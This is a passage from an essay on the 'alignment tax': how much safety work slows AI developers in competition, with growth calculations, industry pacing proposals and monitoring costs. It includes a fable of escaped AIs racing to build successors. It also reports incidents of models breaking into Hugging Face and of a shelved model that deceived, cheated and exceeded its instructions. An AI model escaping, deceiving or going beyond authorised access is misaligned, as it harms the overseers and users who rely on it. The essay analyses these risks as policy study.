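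Another laboratory built this second AI, which has a similar but less efficient design. It has also escaped, and 1,193 copies of it are running on the internet. They value short-term ingenuity and a rough notion of complexity, and don't much care whether their successors share their goals. Several are recklessly trying new designs. Many of these don't work, and an even larger number barely resemble the originals, but some seem to work.

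The paperclip-maker still has more computing power, but it calculates that it will fall behind for good unless it releases its successor within two hours. It decides to shorten its checks, though these may not be enough.

A single delay did limited damage in the growth example, but a two-day delay is decisive here because the rivals grow faster. If capacity doubles every *D* days, a delay of *d* days puts a rival ahead by a factor of 2^(*d*/*D*). A two-day delay would put the rival ahead by less than half a per cent if capacity doubled every year, but by a factor of almost 17 million if it doubled every two hours.

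interstice meant the story as an illustration, and thought a slower version more realistic, with many brain-like AI systems whose total population rivals humanity's. Systems that copy and modify themselves recklessly would still have an advantage over systems that don't. If some of them spread into space, nobody could oversee the edge of the expansion, and competition might never end.

The later comment about messy models makes a narrower claim, that the alignment tax might stay above some fixed share of total resources for a long time. This claim doesn't depend on two superintelligent AI systems escaping within days of each other. But it also doesn't imply that the careful side loses. That depends on how the tax affects growth and whether the other side bears it too.

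### When the argument fails

The gap stays small if the tax shrinks fast enough. If the careful rival loses 10 per cent of its growth in the first year and the loss halves each year after that, the gap never exceeds about 15 per cent. If it instead loses 10/*n* per cent in year *n*, the gap has no upper limit, but it takes more than 12,000 years to reach a factor of 2.

Alignment can also pay for itself, as it did with InstructGPT. Customers have little use for an agent that lies about its work, so even a reckless company would do this part of alignment. The alignment tax is then only the work that customers wouldn't notice, such as guarding against a betrayal that might never happen.

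Recklessness can cause delays too. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. After the break-in, and signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. A company that skips checks may therefore save less time than it expects, at least when its failures are visible and it has to deal with them itself.

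If designs stop improving, the careful rival can catch up. interstice expects an AI to go through many architecture changes before further changes bring diminishing returns. Suppose the reckless rival reaches the best possible design after 20 years. The careful rival gets there about two years later, and from then on both can make exact copies, which need little new alignment work. But the reckless rival could use those two years to stop the careful one from catching up.

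Competition could also end because one party wins it. A singleton is a single decision-maker able to prevent competition at the highest level, such as a world government or an AI that no rival can challenge. One example is the institution that Finnveden and colleagues imagine, which can refuse to build any successor it doesn't trust. A singleton might still have to do new alignment work for every new design, but it could take as long as it liked.

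interstice thinks that many of the obstacles to alignment would also make it hard for very capable AI systems to cooperate and form a singleton. That seems plausible, since an AI that can't tell whether its own successor shares its goals would probably find it even harder to tell whether a rival will keep a promise. One commenter was more hopeful and expected sparse models to be able to check each other's networks and make "provably honest treaties". Another suggested settling for "weak alignment", in which successors might not accept unlimited correction but would still cooperate to some extent, including when power passes from one system to the next.

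### Values that lose the competition

The reckless copies in the fable don't preserve their goals either. Their successors win by growing faster, whatever their goals are, so the race could end with winners that hold nobody's original values.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more general version of this problem in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In the discussion under *Predicting what future people value* (2023), the post's author explains that Bostrom's paper and an earlier one by the economist Robin Hanson explore how evolutionary pressure might replace compassionate values with ones that compete better, for instance in a race to colonise space. Bostrom thought that in some circumstances only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

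This could happen even if alignment required no resources. Suppose one group spends a tenth of its resources on things it values for their own sake, such as art or helping strangers, while another reinvests everything. The first group falls behind exactly as the careful rival does in the growth example, even though every successor it builds is perfectly aligned.

But a patient group could grow as fast as anyone else by reinvesting everything now and spending on art and kindness once the race is over. Alignment is harder to postpone, because a misaligned successor may not try to fix the problem later.

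### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano distinguishes two main ways of dealing with the alignment tax, as markovial and Dakara note in their reference entry. One is to get people to pay it, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of AI that people already know how to align or making other kinds easier to align. The Alignment Research Center's attempt to explain networks during training belongs to the second approach, as does using AI labour to make alignment research cheaper.

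A good method for reducing the tax keeps working after its inventors have moved on, whereas an agreement to accept the tax has to last as long as the tax does. If both rivals in the growth example accept 10 per cent slower growth, they stay equal. If one of them secretly breaks the agreement, it is only 7 per cent ahead after the first year, which might be hard to notice, but after ten years it is twice as big as the other.

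AI companies have recently said a lot about sharing the expense of alignment. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

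In early September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be difficult. The next day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies have to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within hours, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already taken the opposite position.

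*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a more specific arrangement that OpenAI has since suggested. Developers would have to show at each capability threshold that their safeguards were good enough before going further. A company that holds back alone can lose ground, but under shared rules it would know that its rivals had to meet the same standard. The proposal doesn't specify where the thresholds would be or how to pass the checks.

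Amodei also hopes that competition will lead companies to take on this expense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Publishing safety methods also reduces the alignment tax for everyone who adopts them. Amodei admits that this approach works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

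The disagreement is mostly about how much slowing is necessary. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group argues that this probably requires an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

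These proposals would give researchers more time, which would help most if they could use it to reduce the alignment tax. If every new design required the same amount of alignment work, the parties would have to keep renewing their agreement for as long as they built new designs.

### What companies pay in money and computing

The clearest recent figure is for computing. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models with small classifiers that read the models' internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing required. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol. Since 7 August 2026, it has also used the monitoring whenever Astra, a more capable model, uses tools.

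The company needs this extra computing every time it runs a monitored model. If the figure stays at 20 per cent as models grow, it follows curve (c) of the earlier example, where alignment always takes the same share. A company that needs 20 per cent more computing for everything gets five-sixths as much done. If all its growth came from monitored computing and capacity doubled every year, after six years it would have half the capacity of an unmonitored rival. The real effect must be smaller, because the requirement covers only some of OpenAI's computing, and growth also depends on researchers' ideas.

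Part of this spending is for security and would be worthwhile even if the models were perfectly aligned. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats monitoring, alignment and security as parts of a single response, so it is hard to say how much of the 20 per cent is alignment tax.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also moved people and other resources into safety work, and a comment under StanislavKrym's post says that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This is a recurring expense because those researchers are unavailable for capabilities work for as long as they stay in their new jobs. Amodei also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission.

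### What they pay in lost performance

Huang, Hu and colleagues found that safety training reduced reasoning ability, a loss that would recur whenever developers repeated the training. Preference training, however, made LLaDA 1.5 more capable. Both results date from 2025 and come from research models, and it isn't clear how well they apply to the much larger systems that companies sell.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows a different way of losing performance. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But Ray reports that OpenAI saw what it considered high levels of deception, and that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking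 back.

Some of what made the model better may also have made it less safe. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps looking for ways round obstacles is more useful, but this is a problem when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. This is some evidence against the hope that alignment and usefulness always go together, though customers would hardly have wanted the deception.

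Shelving one model is a one-time loss, but shelving models regularly would be a recurring expense, even if most models passed their safety tests. Suppose one finished model in five failed and had to be thrown away. The company would have to train an average of 1.25 models for every one it released, so each release would take 25 per cent more training.

### What they pay in delay

Anthropic's delay of its next model by at least six weeks is also a one-time setback so far. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident caused the delay and that the company would postpone training further if necessary. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would have spent the time and computing on post-training at this stage anyway. If so, the delay would have set the company back by much less than six weeks.

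How much repeated delays would matter depends on how much progress they lose. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company had to delay every generation of models by six weeks, and each delay shortened its lead by the full six weeks, a six-month lead would be gone after four or five generations.

The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller effect. It estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. At 3 days per generation, it would take about 60 generations to lose six months.

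Amodei has also proposed a recurring delay. Each time a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. The delay is meant to stop AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can follow.

Lifland estimates how long these waits would delay two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

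| Wait after each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

These are uncertain estimates from one model. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Even so, Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait more harshly. Häggström assumes that about six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, and six waits of 14 days total only 84 days.

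The waits delay progress by less than their combined length, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If research stopped completely during each wait, the proportional delay would grow as AI development sped up. A 60-day wait would add 20 per cent to a generation that took 300 days of work, but 200 per cent to one that took 30 days.

A wait would also affect some companies more than others. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same wording, the leading company would have to wait after each new model while the companies behind it caught up.
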